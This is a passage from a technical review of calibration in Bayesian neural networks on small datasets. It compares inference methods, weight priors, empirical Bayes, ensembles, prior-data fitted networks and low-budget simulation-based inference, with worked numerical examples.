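| Probabilistic backpropagation | 32% | 0.81 | 2.92 | 106.78 |

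All of these methods, including HMC, were overconfident. If HMC's intervals contained every test value outside the middle third, they contained only 58% of the test values inside it. By the averaging proof, this overconfidence is not evidence against the model, because the experiment tests only one true function.

Mean-field VI's intervals were nearly as wide as HMC's but had little more than half their coverage, so its main problem was inaccurate average predictions. Missing every value in only the middle third would have left 67% coverage, so it must also have missed many values where it had plenty of data. Results were similar when it started from the average of the HMC samples, so a bad starting point was not the cause.

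Allowing correlations between weights helped only a little. For the first task, Yao and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian with all correlations directly to the HMC samples, and both the mean and the variance of its predictions were far from HMC's. A single Gaussian therefore cannot represent the exact posterior, even in a network with one hidden layer of 50 units.

The ensemble had nearly the same coverage as HMC but a much worse NLL, because a few test values lay far outside its intervals. Yao and colleagues found ensembles unreliable. The ensembles' uncertainty estimates were good when the random starts led to different functions and poor when they led to similar ones, as in one of the two-class problems. That problem had 80 training points from overlapping classes, and all methods had an accuracy between 81% and 86%. HMC and SG-MCMC with momentum had NLLs of about 0.33, mean-field VI 0.43,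 the ensemble 0.60 and the variational method with correlations 2.36.

Marquardt, Rodemann and Augustin, in *An Empirical Study of Prior-Data Conflicts in Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked whether a Bayesian network becomes more uncertain when its prior contradicts the data. They generated 30,000 observations from a network with known weights and fitted two mean-field networks of the same shape. Both priors had a scale of 1, but one was centred on the true weights and the other on zero. The first network fitted the data well and the second did not, but their posterior variances were about the same.

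This would be expected even from exact inference in a linear model with Gaussian noise, where the posterior precision is JᵀJ/s² + I/σ². That formula includes the prior's scale but not its centre or the observed outcomes. For example, if an analyst measures a quantity twice with noise variance 1, under a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior variance is 1/3 whether the measurements average 0.5 or 50. So the reported uncertainty can't reveal a badly centred prior. Marquardt and colleagues suggest fitting the model under several priors and taking the union of the resulting intervals, which becomes wide where the fits disagree. Their dataset has almost three observations for each of the 10,601 weights, so it is not small, but the variance formula holds at any size.

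### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble covers several peaks of the posterior but ignores the spread around each one, while the Laplace approximation covers the spread around a single peak. Combining them should improve on either alone. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using two image datasets, one of film-review sentences and one of molecules. They trained 30 networks for each combination of model and dataset and built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members.

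Each member was either a plain MAP network or a MAP network with a posterior around it. The posterior was a last-layer Laplace approximation, the same approximation reshaped to be non-Gaussian, or SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training. The prior variance of the Laplace methods and the learning rate of SWAG were tuned on the validation log-likelihood.

Single Bayesian networks were better calibrated than single MAP networks. Among five methods ranked by ECE, MAP had an average rank of 4.1 and the reshaped Laplace approximation 1.8. In ensembles of five networks the order reversed, with MAP at 1.9 and Laplace at 3.7, and in ensembles of twenty the ranks were 2.2 and 3.6. The log-likelihood ranks changed in the same way, but more slowly as members were added. Ensembles of Bayesian networks did better than MAP ensembles on out-of-distribution data, but their in-distribution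 predictions were often worse.

A plausible explanation is that disagreement between the ensemble members already supplies most of the missing epistemic uncertainty, so extra spread around each member mainly adds worse networks to the average. In several cases, averaging each member's late weights into a single network and ensembling the results worked better than the full SWAG ensembles, which is consistent with this explanation. All four datasets are much larger than those a small laboratory has, and each member's own uncertainty should matter more with fewer examples. However, training twenty networks on a small tabular dataset takes little computation, so a plain ensemble is a sensible baseline there too.

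### Prior family, method and temperature

Cheng and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, crossing four families of weight prior with seven approximate methods and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The priors were the Gaussian, the Laplace (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian), the Student-t and the Cauchy, which has the heaviest tails. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST (clothing images) and an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, all without data augmentation. The baseline was ordinary training with weight decay.

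Two of the seven methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, were versions of mean-field VI. The third was a linearised Laplace approximation with diagonal curvature. The other four train a group of networks, called particles, together. Each update moves a particle towards higher posterior density and pushes it away from the others. In Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), each particle follows a weighted average of all the particles' gradients, while in Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD) each follows its own. Each of these has a weight-space version, which keeps the particles' weights apart, and a function-space version, which keeps their predictions apart.

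For every combination, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes, chose the setting with the highest validation accuracy, and averaged three runs. They measured accuracy, NLL, ECE and the root Brier score.

For each method and dataset, the curves for the four prior families nearly coincided at all temperatures. Results differed most between priors for WGD on FashionMNIST, but even there the differences were much smaller than those between methods. Mean-field VI gave the weakest results overall, even at its best temperatures. The Laplace approximation had a good NLL but a poor ECE. The particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training on all the measures. Temperature had a large effect on the three Gaussian approximations, a slight effect on the function-space particle methods and almost none on the weight-space ones.

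Cheng and colleagues suggest that weight-space particles may end up computing similar functions, so sharpening the posterior changes little. They advise choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then considering the prior family.

Three features of the design limit how far these results apply to small datasets. The training sets were full-size, with tens of thousands of images, where the prior has the least influence. The prior scale was fixed, so only the shape of the prior varied. Settings were chosen by accuracy, which can select badly calibrated models, and Cheng and colleagues attribute a spike in the Laplace results for NLL and ECE to this.

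A low temperature also makes the prior families more alike, because the exponent 1/T applies to the prior too. At T = 0.01, a Cauchy density proportional to 1/(1 + w²) becomes 1/(1 + w²)¹⁰⁰, which is very close to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.07. The Student-t loses its heavy tails in the same way, so three of the four priors were nearly Gaussian over most of the temperature range. This effect can't explain the agreement at T = 1, which is therefore better evidence that the prior family matters little for these approximate methods on large datasets.

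### Which methods erred in which direction

The table gives the direction of the errors where the published figures show it. Kim, Cheng and colleagues, and Jordahn and colleagues report ECE or ranks, which do not show direction.

| Method | Overconfident | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|
| MAP training | CIFAR-10, in the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues | No case found |
| Mean-field VI and simpler variational methods | 46% coverage with 82 training points (Yao and colleagues) | 100 to 10,000 images, with one shared variance (Harvey and colleagues) |
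| Laplace approximation | No case found | 100 and 1,000 images, with the prior centred on pretrained weights (Harvey and colleagues) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60% coverage (Yao and colleagues) | No case found |
| Deep ensemble | 84% coverage (Yao and colleagues) | No case found |
| SG-MCMC without momentum | 75% coverage (Yao and colleagues) | No case found |
| SG-MCMC with momentum | 86% coverage (Yao and colleagues) | Wider intervals than HMC in both regression tasks (Yao and colleagues) |
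| HMC | 86% coverage (Yao and colleagues) | Slightly, on CIFAR-10, in the study by Izmailov and colleagues |

Variational methods appear in both columns, as expected from the mathematics of the mean-field approximation. Studies can also use the same name for different models. The Laplace approximation of Harvey and colleagues either matched MAP training or gave all classes equal probability, depending only on where they centred the prior. Yao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues fixed the prior scale in advance, Jordahn and colleagues tuned it for the Laplace methods, and Borgohain and colleagues had no prior scale. A method with a tuned prior will usually look better calibrated than the same method with a default one, so rankings from these studies can't be combined.

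The studies also differ in how many labels each method received beyond its training set. Kim's networks had up to 59,940 validation images. In the comparison by Borgohain and colleagues, the recalibrated networks used about 20% more examples than the Bayesian one, which makes the Bayesian result more impressive. Someone with only 200 labelled cases has to take calibration cases out of the training set, and the table of small datasets shows how badly a correction fitted to a few dozen cases can perform.

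The smallest datasets have the least reliable test scores. The cancer recurrence dataset leaves 39 patients for testing. About 24% of the patients in that dataset had a recurrence, and predicting that probability for everyone would give an expected NLL of about 0.55. The Bayesian network, the best method there, had an NLL of 0.54. With 39 patients, the standard error of an NLL near this level is about 0.08, almost twice the gap between the Bayesian network and the uncorrected network. Comparing methods on the same patients removes part of that noise.

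## Experiments that change the prior

Most of the comparisons above kept the prior fixed and changed the inference method. Experiments that change the prior should show how much of the miscalibration on small datasets comes from the usual Gaussian prior. There is little evidence, because most researchers who propose a better prior report accuracy and NLL, and few report coverage or ECE for small training sets.

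### Copying the weights of trained networks

A prior should give reasonable probability to weights that work, so Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, examined the weights that ordinary training produces. They trained without weight decay so that no prior could influence the weights. In a fully connected network for MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. In convolutional networks, whose filters are 3 × 3 grids of weights that slide over the image, neighbouring weights in a filter were strongly correlated.

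Compared with a weight of zero, a Laplace prior with variance 1 lowers the log density by 7.1 for a weight of 5, while a Gaussian with the same variance lowers it by 12.5. For a weight of 1, the Laplace prior lowers it by 1.4 and the Gaussian by 0.5. The Laplace prior therefore allows a few large weights and pushes the others harder towards zero. A correlated Gaussian prior sets the covariance between two weights in a filter to exp(−d), where d is the distance between their positions, so direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.37.

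The correlations change which patterns a random filter responds to. On a uniform patch of nine pixels with value 1, the filter's response has variance 9 if its weights are independent and about 25 if they are correlated. On a checkerboard of +1 and −1, the variances are 9 and about 4. The correlated prior favours filters that respond more to smooth patches than to pixel noise, which suits photographs.

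Fortuin and colleagues sampled the posteriors with SG-MCMC, using five chains for each combination of network, prior and temperature. The table gives their findings.

| Network and data | Prior with the best error and NLL | Cold posterior effect under that prior | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Heavy-tailed | Gone or reversed | Worse than with the Gaussian |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | Heavy-tailed | Gone or reversed | Better than with the Gaussian |
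| Convolutional, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Correlated, by a small margin | Still present | Heavy-tailed priors better on FashionMNIST |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Correlated | Larger than with the Gaussian | Correlated prior best at low temperatures |

For fully connected networks, this result supports the view that the standard Gaussian prior causes the cold posterior effect. For the ResNet, the better prior enlarged the effect because it helped more at low temperatures than at T = 1. The ResNet runs used data augmentation, and the effect almost disappeared when Fortuin and colleagues removed it. The likelihood was therefore probably wrong as well, which a better prior cannot correct.

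On MNIST, the heavy-tailed priors improved negative log-likelihood but worsened calibration, which was measured on rotated digits, which are shifted inputs.

These networks were trained on 50,000 or more images. The closest evidence for small datasets comes from the UCI regression tasks, where heavy-tailed priors offered little or no benefit. Fortuin and colleagues do not expect any one prior to be best for all architectures and tasks. They also note that a diagonal Gaussian approximation limits the effect of a non-Gaussian prior, which may partly explain why Cheng and colleagues found so little difference between prior families.

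### Fitting the prior scale to the data

An alternative is to fit the prior to the training data, which is called empirical Bayes. This usually means choosing the prior scale that maximises the marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is lower when the scale is too small, because few functions drawn from the prior come near the data, and when it is too large, because the prior spreads its probability over many datasets that did not occur.

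Choosing the prior variance τ² by maximizing the marginal likelihood can overfit badly. In the earlier example, a single unknown is measured twice, with a noise variance of 1 and a true prior variance of 1. The average measurement ȳ has variance τ² + 1/2, so the marginal likelihood is highest at τ² = ȳ² − 1/2, or at zero if that is negative, which happens 44% of the time. The fitted prior then puts all its probability on zero, and the 95% interval for the unknown has zero width. Overall, the intervals contain the true value only about 49% of the time. A fixed prior with a variance ten times too small did about as badly.

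The same method works well if many unknowns share one scale. With 50 unknowns, each measured twice, the estimate of τ² has a standard error of about 0.3. An estimate of 0.7 gives intervals with about 93% coverage, and an estimate of 1.3 gives about 96%.

The number of weights in a network does not show which of these cases applies. The marginal likelihood depends on the scale only through directions in weight space that change the fitted values. The alloy network has at most 50 of these, and often far fewer that matter. Its other 3,101 directions provide no evidence about the scale. The fitted scale applies to them only because the modeller assumed that all directions share one scale, and predictions away from the training examples depend on that assumption.

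Researchers disagree about how well learning the prior from data works in practice. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) states that learning the variance of a Gaussian prior always clearly improves on fixing it. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) notes that early attempts, which maximised the ELBO instead of the marginal likelihood, sometimes gave worse results. The mathematics supports the more cautious account, at least for the ELBO. In Ober's 12-weight regression, maximising the ELBO gave mean-field VI a prior that was too narrow. Estimates of the marginal likelihood can also mislead, as in the fine-tuning experiments where the Laplace approximation gave every class nearly the same probability.

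### Deep ensembles as a fitted prior

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues study empirical Bayes with no restriction on the prior, maximising the ELBO over both the approximate posterior q and the prior. For any q, the best prior is q itself, because that makes the KL penalty zero. Only the expected log-likelihood remains, and it is highest when q puts all its probability on weight settings that maximise the likelihood. Every optimal prior is therefore a distribution over these weight settings, and it equals its own posterior.

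If all five networks in a deep ensemble reach the maximum likelihood, the ensemble's average is an exact Bayesian average under a prior that depends on the training data. This prior gives each trained network a probability of 1/5. Bayes' rule multiplies all five probabilities by the same likelihood, so the posterior probabilities are also 1/5 each.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues conclude that this justifies ensembles and helps explain their success, but the theorem is too permissive to support that conclusion. It also holds for a single best-fitting network, which has no epistemic uncertainty, if the prior puts all its probability on one point. The marginal likelihood is the same for one network, five similar ones, or five that disagree strongly on the fifty-first alloy, so it cannot explain why ensembles give better uncertainty estimates than single networks. The averaging proof does not help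 either, since it assumes that the truth is drawn from the prior, and here the prior depends on the data.

The theorem also assumes that the likelihood has a maximum. A network that predicts its own noise level can fit 50 measurements exactly and reduce the predicted noise towards zero, so its likelihood grows without limit unless something bounds the weights. Early stopping and weight decay prevent this in practice, but they also keep the networks away from the maximum that the theorem describes.

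Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are optimal and that their result gives no criterion for choosing among them. They suggest that such priors may be too strong, and that choosing the most diverse one, or spreading some probability around the best-fitting networks, might improve the uncertainty estimates. They also cite Abe and colleagues, who found that a single larger network as accurate as an ensemble also matches its uncertainty estimates. This suggests that ensembles improve uncertainty estimates mainly by improving accuracy.

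### Matching a Gaussian process

An engineer may know roughly how much alloy strengths vary and how quickly they change with composition. A Gaussian process can express both beliefs directly. Tran and colleagues use one as a target and tune the weight prior until the network's function prior resembles it. A common choice for the covariance between the outputs at inputs x and x′ is

α² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / l²)

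The amplitude α is the standard deviation of the function at any one input. The lengthscale l controls how quickly the function varies. The outputs at two inputs have a correlation of 0.78 when the inputs are a distance l/2 apart, 0.37 at l and 0.02 at 2l. Tran and colleagues usually draw both numbers from a log-normal distribution, so the modeller doesn't need to know them exactly.

The method then works as follows:

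1. Choose a family of weight priors with adjustable parameters. The simplest has one variance for the weights and one for the biases of each layer, so the alloy network has six parameters. A second family puts an inverse-gamma distribution on those variances, and a third transforms a Gaussian into a more flexible shape.
2. Choose a set of inputs at which to compare functions. Tran and colleagues use training inputs and random points from the input domain.
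3. Draw random functions from the network's prior and from the Gaussian process, and evaluate them at those inputs.
4. Estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of function values, using an auxiliary network trained to tell them apart. This distance is the average amount by which one would have to move values from one distribution to obtain the other.
5. Adjust the prior's parameters to reduce the distance, and repeat from step 2.

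At a single input, the Wasserstein distance between two zero-mean Gaussians is 0.8 times the difference between their standard deviations. The alloy network with unit-variance weights has an output standard deviation of 79, so its distance from a target with a standard deviation of 1 is about 62. Comparing many inputs at once also penalises functions that vary too quickly or too slowly.

Because the procedure uses the training inputs but not the measured strengths, it avoids the overfitting of empirical Bayes, and the averaging proof applies if the target describes the problem correctly. After tuning, Tran and colleagues sample the posterior with stochastic-gradient HMC.

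Their small-data example used 64 noisy measurements of a function drawn from a Gaussian process, with a gap in the inputs. In the gap, a three-layer network was overconfident under the standard priors but kept the right amplitude and lengthscale under the three tuned priors. With the tanh activation and layer sums divided by the square root of the width, functions drawn from a standard Gaussian prior become nearly flat as the network gets deeper. Networks that all produce nearly flat functions agree in the gap, so the average prediction is too certain. The cause was different in the ReLU networks described earlier, whose outputs were far too large.

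The example favours the tuned priors, because the true function came from the kind of process they imitate. Tran and colleagues also report large and systematic improvements over other priors and approximate methods on a wide range of regression and classification problems, including some with convolutional networks. They chose a Gaussian process as the target because these models have succeeded elsewhere, and they describe this choice as heuristic.

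The modeller still has to choose the lengthscale, and with few data this choice strongly affects the predictions. Suppose the amplitude is 1 and there is one measurement with a noise variance of 0.1. One lengthscale away from the measurement, the posterior standard deviation of the function is 0.94. Doubling the lengthscale reduces it to 0.67 at the same point. In a two-class example by Tran and colleagues, short lengthscales and large amplitudes gave complicated decision boundaries, while long lengthscales and small amplitudes gave boundaries that were too smooth. It is easier to have an informed opinion about a lengthscale than about a weight prior.

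Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, object that this approach reduces Bayesian deep learning to approximate Gaussian process inference. The objection is strong for 50 alloys, because exact Gaussian process inference takes a fraction of a second and needs no network. Tuning a network is more useful when the dataset is too large for exact inference or when the network's architecture helps, as convolutions do for images. A prior designed for simulation-based inference also works by matching a network to a chosen function prior.

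### Pretrained weights as a prior

Data from another task can also inform the prior. According to Rochussen and Fortuin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2022) take the approximate posterior from a large pretraining task and use it as the prior for fine-tuning on a smaller one. If both datasets came from the same function, this would simply be Bayes' rule applied in two stages:

p(w | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | w) p(w | D₁)

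But the two tasks usually differ, so the first posterior is too narrow as a prior for the second. Suppose a laboratory has measured one quantity 1,000 times with noise variance 1, and now measures a related quantity ten times. The two true values differ by a random amount with variance 0.1. The first posterior has a variance of 0.001, so using it unchanged as the prior is like adding 1,000 measurements of the wrong quantity. The resulting 95% intervals contain the new quantity only 16% of the time.

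Widening the prior variance to 0.101 restores 95% coverage. The posterior standard deviation is 0.22, compared with 0.30 if the laboratory ignores the old data and uses a prior variance of 1. Pretraining therefore makes the intervals about a quarter shorter without worsening calibration, provided that the laboratory knows how much the two quantities differ. One pair of tasks gives very little information about that difference.

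Harvey and colleagues found the same sensitivity when fine-tuning real networks. With the prior centred on pretrained weights, ECE at 100 images depended heavily on how each method chose the prior's variance and fitted the posterior. A well-centred prior can still give poor calibration if its variance is wrong.

### Learning the prior from many related datasets

With many related datasets, one can learn both the centre and the spread of the weight prior. Rochussen and Fortuin fit one prior to a whole collection of datasets, such as a rainfall map for each of several thousand days. The prior for the weights entering each unit is a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance.

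Fitting the prior requires a posterior for every dataset in the collection, and running a separate inference for each would take too long. Rochussen and Fortuin instead train auxiliary networks that help to compute the posterior directly from the data. As in the network of Fisher and Marzouk, fixing the earlier layers turns the last layer into a linear regression with an exact posterior. The hidden layers have no observed targets. For each hidden layer, an auxiliary network therefore takes each labelled example and outputs an artificial target for every unit, along with a noise level. Every layer then becomes a linear regression, and the posterior covariance S of the weights entering a unit satisfies

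S⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + ΦᵀΛΦ

where Σ is the prior covariance, Φ holds the previous layer's outputs for all examples, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with one over each noise variance. The method samples the first layer's weights, computes that layer's outputs, uses them to find the posterior of the second layer, and continues to the output. Because each layer depends on the sampled weights below it, the approximation includes correlations between layers, which mean-field VI excludes.

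Rochussen and Fortuin train the prior and the auxiliary networks together. They split each dataset into a context part, which the model learns from, and a target part, which it must predict, then maximise the log predictive density of the target part plus the ELBO of the context part. With unlimited datasets, this sum rewards accurate posteriors, a prior that matches the source of the datasets, and good predictions. In practice, training with the ELBO alone tended to get stuck near the standard prior, and training with the predictive term alone either modelled the data badly or failed numerically.

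The learned priors can describe quite unusual functions. Rochussen and Fortuin learned priors from 100,000 artificial datasets of each of several kinds, including sawtooth waves, functions that jump between −1 and 1, and simulated heartbeats. Functions drawn from these priors looked almost the same as the real ones. This is good evidence that restricting weight priors to Gaussians is less limiting than many researchers feared, since a Gaussian over weights can imply a function prior with several distinct peaks. However, the experiments show only that suitable Gaussian priors exist, and these were learned from a very large number of datasets.

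### A good prior does not replace good inference

Rochussen and Fortuin then tested whether the inference method still matters under a good prior. They ran six methods under both a standard Gaussian prior, with variance inversely proportional to width, and the learned prior. The methods were SWAG, mean-field VI, a single-step version of HMC, full HMC, their own layerwise method, and an earlier variational method that also uses artificial targets but only at a limited set of inputs.

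Three of the four problems were artificial, with 16 test datasets each. The context parts had between 2 and 50 examples, and the network had two hidden layers of 48 units and about 2,500 weights, so data were scarce. The fourth problem was to fill in rainfall maps of central Europe from location and temperature. The test maps had no observations in Switzerland, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior.

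The learned prior almost always improved both the log predictive density and the mean absolute error. For the rainfall maps, functions drawn from the two priors show why. The standard prior produced negative rainfall and rough patterns that followed the temperature too closely. The learned prior produced mostly non-negative rainfall in scattered patches, with large dry areas.

The methods still differed considerably under the learned prior. This fits the averaging proof, which requires both a correct prior and accurate inference. In a separate experiment, Rochussen and Fortuin measured the inference error directly. They drew 24 data points from a network's own prior, so that the prior was correct, and estimated log p(D) with ten million draws. The gap between this estimate and a method's ELBO measures the error of its approximation. The gap was large for mean-field VI and for a Gaussian with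 correlations between all the weights. The ELBOs of these two methods also favoured a noise level above the true one, so choosing the noise with them would make the intervals for new measurements too wide. The layerwise method came close to the exact posterior.

The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence about calibration. Rochussen and Fortuin do not report coverage or ECE, and the log predictive density may have improved partly because the errors in the average predictions fell. All six methods assumed a noise standard deviation of 0.05, but the true value for the jumping functions was 0.01, so even a method that knew those functions exactly would lose about 1.1 in log density per point. This mismatch affects both priors equally, so it does not explain the improvement, but it means that the likelihood was wrong while the prior was nearly right. The HMC runs also kept only 90 samples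 per dataset, which makes them a less reliable reference than the long chains described earlier.

### When there are few related datasets

Few laboratories have 100,000 related datasets, so Rochussen and Fortuin tested two problems with far fewer. In the first, they predicted the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from size and weight. They trained on the male and female animals (two datasets with 2,835 animals in total) and tested on the infants, using a quarter of the infants as context. In the second, they used 100 features of a mouse bone-marrow cell's gene expression to predict how far the cell had developed. They trained on ten groups of cells, the smallest with nine cells, and tested on another group, using about 66 labelled cells as context. The network for this problem had four hidden layers of 96 units and about 38,000 weights.

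A fully learnable prior can overfit when there are few datasets to learn it from. In the abalone network, the prior's means and covariances contain more than 250,000 numbers, which must be learned from only two datasets. Rochussen and Fortuin therefore kept the standard Gaussian prior for some weights and learned the prior for the others, starting from the first layer. Learning 80% of the prior worked best on abalone, and learning 50% worked best on the bone-marrow cells. Networks with these partly learnable priors also beat networks with a standard prior and several *neural processes*, which are models that learn directly from many datasets how to map a small dataset to predictions. On abalone, the fully learnable prior and the neural processes clearly overfitted.

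This is the most relevant result for a laboratory with a few old datasets, but the evidence is limited. Each problem had one test dataset, and the four repetitions changed only the random seeds, so each problem tested only one true function. The 80% and 50% values are also simply those that did best on the test data. To choose the share in advance, a laboratory would have to hold out one of its related datasets, and a laboratory with two would then have only one to learn from.

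Rochussen and Fortuin say that finding a good weight prior remains an unsolved problem for a laboratory with a single dataset. Such a laboratory can either choose a function prior by judgement, as Tran and colleagues do, or fit a few scales by marginal likelihood and accept the risk that the data do not determine them.

### Networks trained on simulated datasets

Prior-data fitted networks replace the weight prior with a distribution over datasets, defined by a program that generates random datasets. Their developers simulate millions of datasets with this program and train one large network to predict a hidden label from the other rows of the same dataset. Given the rows for 50 alloys and the composition of a new one, the network outputs a predictive distribution in a single pass, with no further training.

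The training objective leads to Bayesian predictions because NLL is a proper scoring rule. If the next label is "strong" in 70% of the simulated datasets that match the observed rows, the network minimizes its expected loss by predicting 70%, which is the posterior predictive probability under the simulation program. A real network only approximates this minimum.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, used a prior for which accurate sampling is possible. They generated labels from a small Bayesian neural network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 8 or 16 ReLU units, and standard Gaussian weights, and trained prior-data fitted networks on 3.2 million such datasets. As a reference, they ran 24 sampling chains on each of 512 test datasets at sizes from 4 to 4,096 examples, using the microcanonical method of Sommer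 and colleagues. Adding chains beyond about 12 hardly changed the reference's NLL.

Hülskamp and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with the true ones and summarised the relation by a calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated forecaster, below 1 for an overconfident one and above 1 for an underconfident one. The sampler and the fitted network were both well calibrated, with slopes within 0.03 of 1 for 64 or more examples.

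The sampler's result is the most direct test described so far of the averaging proof on neural networks. The larger network has 369 weights, almost six for each of the 64 labels, but its predictions were still calibrated on average over the test datasets. The prior was right here only because the same distribution generated the data.

The fitted network still did not match the posterior exactly, and its average NLL was slightly worse than the sampler's. At 64 examples, 10% of the inputs accounted for 60% to 66% of the total divergence from the reference. These inputs lay near the boundary between the classes, where the sampling chains also disagreed most. Relative to a single sampling chain, the network approximated the reference better on smaller datasets. At 64 examples, its divergence was 1.7 to 3 times that of a single chain, depending on the mix of dataset sizes in its training. At 4,096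 examples, its divergence was 5.5 to 11 times that of a single chain, and the network had become underconfident about inputs that should have been clear.

A calibrated forecaster can therefore still differ noticeably from the exact posterior, because errors in both directions cancel in the average. The regression version of the test gave similar results. The network came close to the sampler overall, and most of the gap came from datasets with little noise, where its central predictions were less accurate and its intervals were wider, which compensated for the error.

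The fitted network agreed less closely with the sampler on unusual inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3 and generated labels from the same small networks. The exact posterior remains valid under this change, because the prior on the networks' weights does not depend on the inputs. The fitted network did increasingly worse than the sampler as the factor grew, at every dataset size from 64 upwards. It had learned to imitate Bayesian inference mainly for the kinds of input common in its training.

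Real datasets add another source of error, because the simulation program may not describe them. The programs behind current models generate data from random causal graphs with hidden variables. Sampling from their exact posterior is impractical, so nobody can measure how closely a model matches it. Training several models independently and comparing them gives a partial check. On real tables, models that differed only in their random seeds and simulated data predicted different classes in about 6% to 8% of cases, and training on more simulated data reduced this disagreement only slowly.

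Averaging eight such models (four for the largest size) improved the log predictive density by 1.7% to 3.1% at 1,000 rows. Sampling the weights around each model added at most another 0.4%. Both methods reduce random errors in training but leave any error that all the models share, including one from an unsuitable simulation program. A laboratory with 50 alloys also cannot easily adjust that program to reflect what it knows about alloys, because changing the prior means retraining the large network.

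## Use in the sciences with few data

Hülskamp and colleagues found Bayesian networks well calibrated when the labels were generated from the weight prior. Scientists can't arrange this for real data on alloys, galaxies or patients. Poor coverage in a real application can come from the prior, the likelihood or the approximation, and the coverage figure alone doesn't show which. The most informative applied studies deliberately vary one of these three.

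### Inferring a simulator's parameters from a few runs

A cosmological simulator takes parameters θ, such as the density of matter, and produces a random artificial universe x. Scientists want to infer p(θ | x), the distribution over the parameters that could have produced an observed universe. They can't calculate it directly with Bayes' rule because the simulator involves too many hidden random steps to calculate the likelihood of x. In neural simulation-based inference, they draw values of θ from a prior, run the simulator on each to produce one training example, and train a network to turn x into a distribution over θ.

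Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied inference when scientists can run a simulator only ten to a few hundred times. The scientists choose the prior over the simulator's parameters and know it exactly, but the prior over the network's weights is as hard to choose as in any other network.

Researchers measure calibration on many simulated cases, where the true θ is known because it is an input to the simulator. For each case, they take the smallest region of θ that holds, say, 95% of the predicted probability, and then count how often this region contains the true θ.

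With an independent Gaussian weight prior, a Bayesian neural network's credible regions can have the wrong coverage even before training. Suppose a parameter θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, but the average prediction of untrained networks is a bell curve with 95% of its probability between 3 and 7. That region contains the true value only 40% of the time. Delaunoy and colleagues tried Gaussian weight priors with several scales on a standard test problem called SLCP, and none was calibrated. They argue that training on a few simulations can't be expected to correct this.

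### Starting from a calibrated answer

A network that ignored x and always returned the simulator's own prior, p(θ), would be perfectly calibrated, because the true θ is a draw from that prior. It would also be useless. Delaunoy and colleagues therefore centre a Gaussian process on this answer, let functions vary around it, and tune the weight prior to match:

1. Set the mean of the Gaussian process at every pair (θ, x) to p(θ). In their tests this prior is uniform, so the mean is a constant, C.
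2. Choose how far and how quickly the functions vary. They use a standard deviation of C/2, and two outputs have a high correlation only if both their θ values and their x values are close.
3. Give every weight its own Gaussian prior, with an adjustable mean and standard deviation.
4. Draw pairs (θ, x) uniformly from their possible ranges. This takes no simulator runs if the ranges are known.
5. Adjust the weight prior so that random networks resemble the Gaussian process more closely at these pairs, as Tran and colleagues do, but measure the difference by the KL divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance. Repeat with new pairs.

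The divergence includes the entropy of the network's outputs, which has no usable formula, so they estimate its gradient from the sampled networks. The match can't be exact, because a Gaussian process with mean C and standard deviation C/2 is negative about 2% of the time, while the network produces only valid probability densities, which are never negative. They consider this harmless because the divergence covers only functions the network can produce.

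The average over the Gaussian process is provably calibrated for any choice in step 2, because this average is the process's mean, and the mean is the calibrated answer. In the SLCP test, the tuned weight prior was also almost perfectly calibrated before training.

This guarantee holds only before training. In the earlier two-class example, two weight priors gave the same prediction with no labels but very different predictions after one label. Similarly, two Gaussian processes centred on p(θ) can give very different predictions after the first ten simulations, and their calibration then depends on the spread and lengthscale from step 2.

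### Coverage from ten simulations upwards

Delaunoy and colleagues tested the method on four problems: a two-parameter problem with crescent-shaped posteriors, SLCP, a predator–prey model and a grid model of an epidemic. They fitted the networks with mean-field variational inference, averaged 100 sampled networks for each prediction, and reported the median of three runs. Their calibration measure averages actual minus nominal coverage over all levels from 0 to 100%, so a positive value means underconfidence.

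With the tuned prior and T = 1, this measure was generally positive even with about ten simulations. An ordinary network was overconfident with so few simulations, and in the SLCP example its 95% region excluded most of the plausible parameter values. Earlier work had found that ensembles of five ordinary networks improve calibration in this setting. These ensembles capture epistemic uncertainty, but the Bayesian networks were more reliable with few simulations. A third approach, which adds a penalty during training, improved calibration by inflating aleatoric uncertainty.

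At T = 1, the Bayesian networks needed many more simulations than the other methods to give the true parameters as high a density. Mean-field VI probably explains both this and the networks' caution. The main network has roughly a million weights, and with ten simulations a mean-field approximation to so large a network tends to stay close to its prior. This is normally a defect, but here the prior's average is calibrated, so staying close to it gives vague but safe estimates. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty fits this explanation. With the fewest simulations, epistemic uncertainty was low because the sampled networks were all slight variations on p(θ). It rose as the networks moved away from the prior, then fell with more data. Low epistemic uncertainty on a small dataset can therefore mean that the sampled networks have all learned almost nothing from the data.

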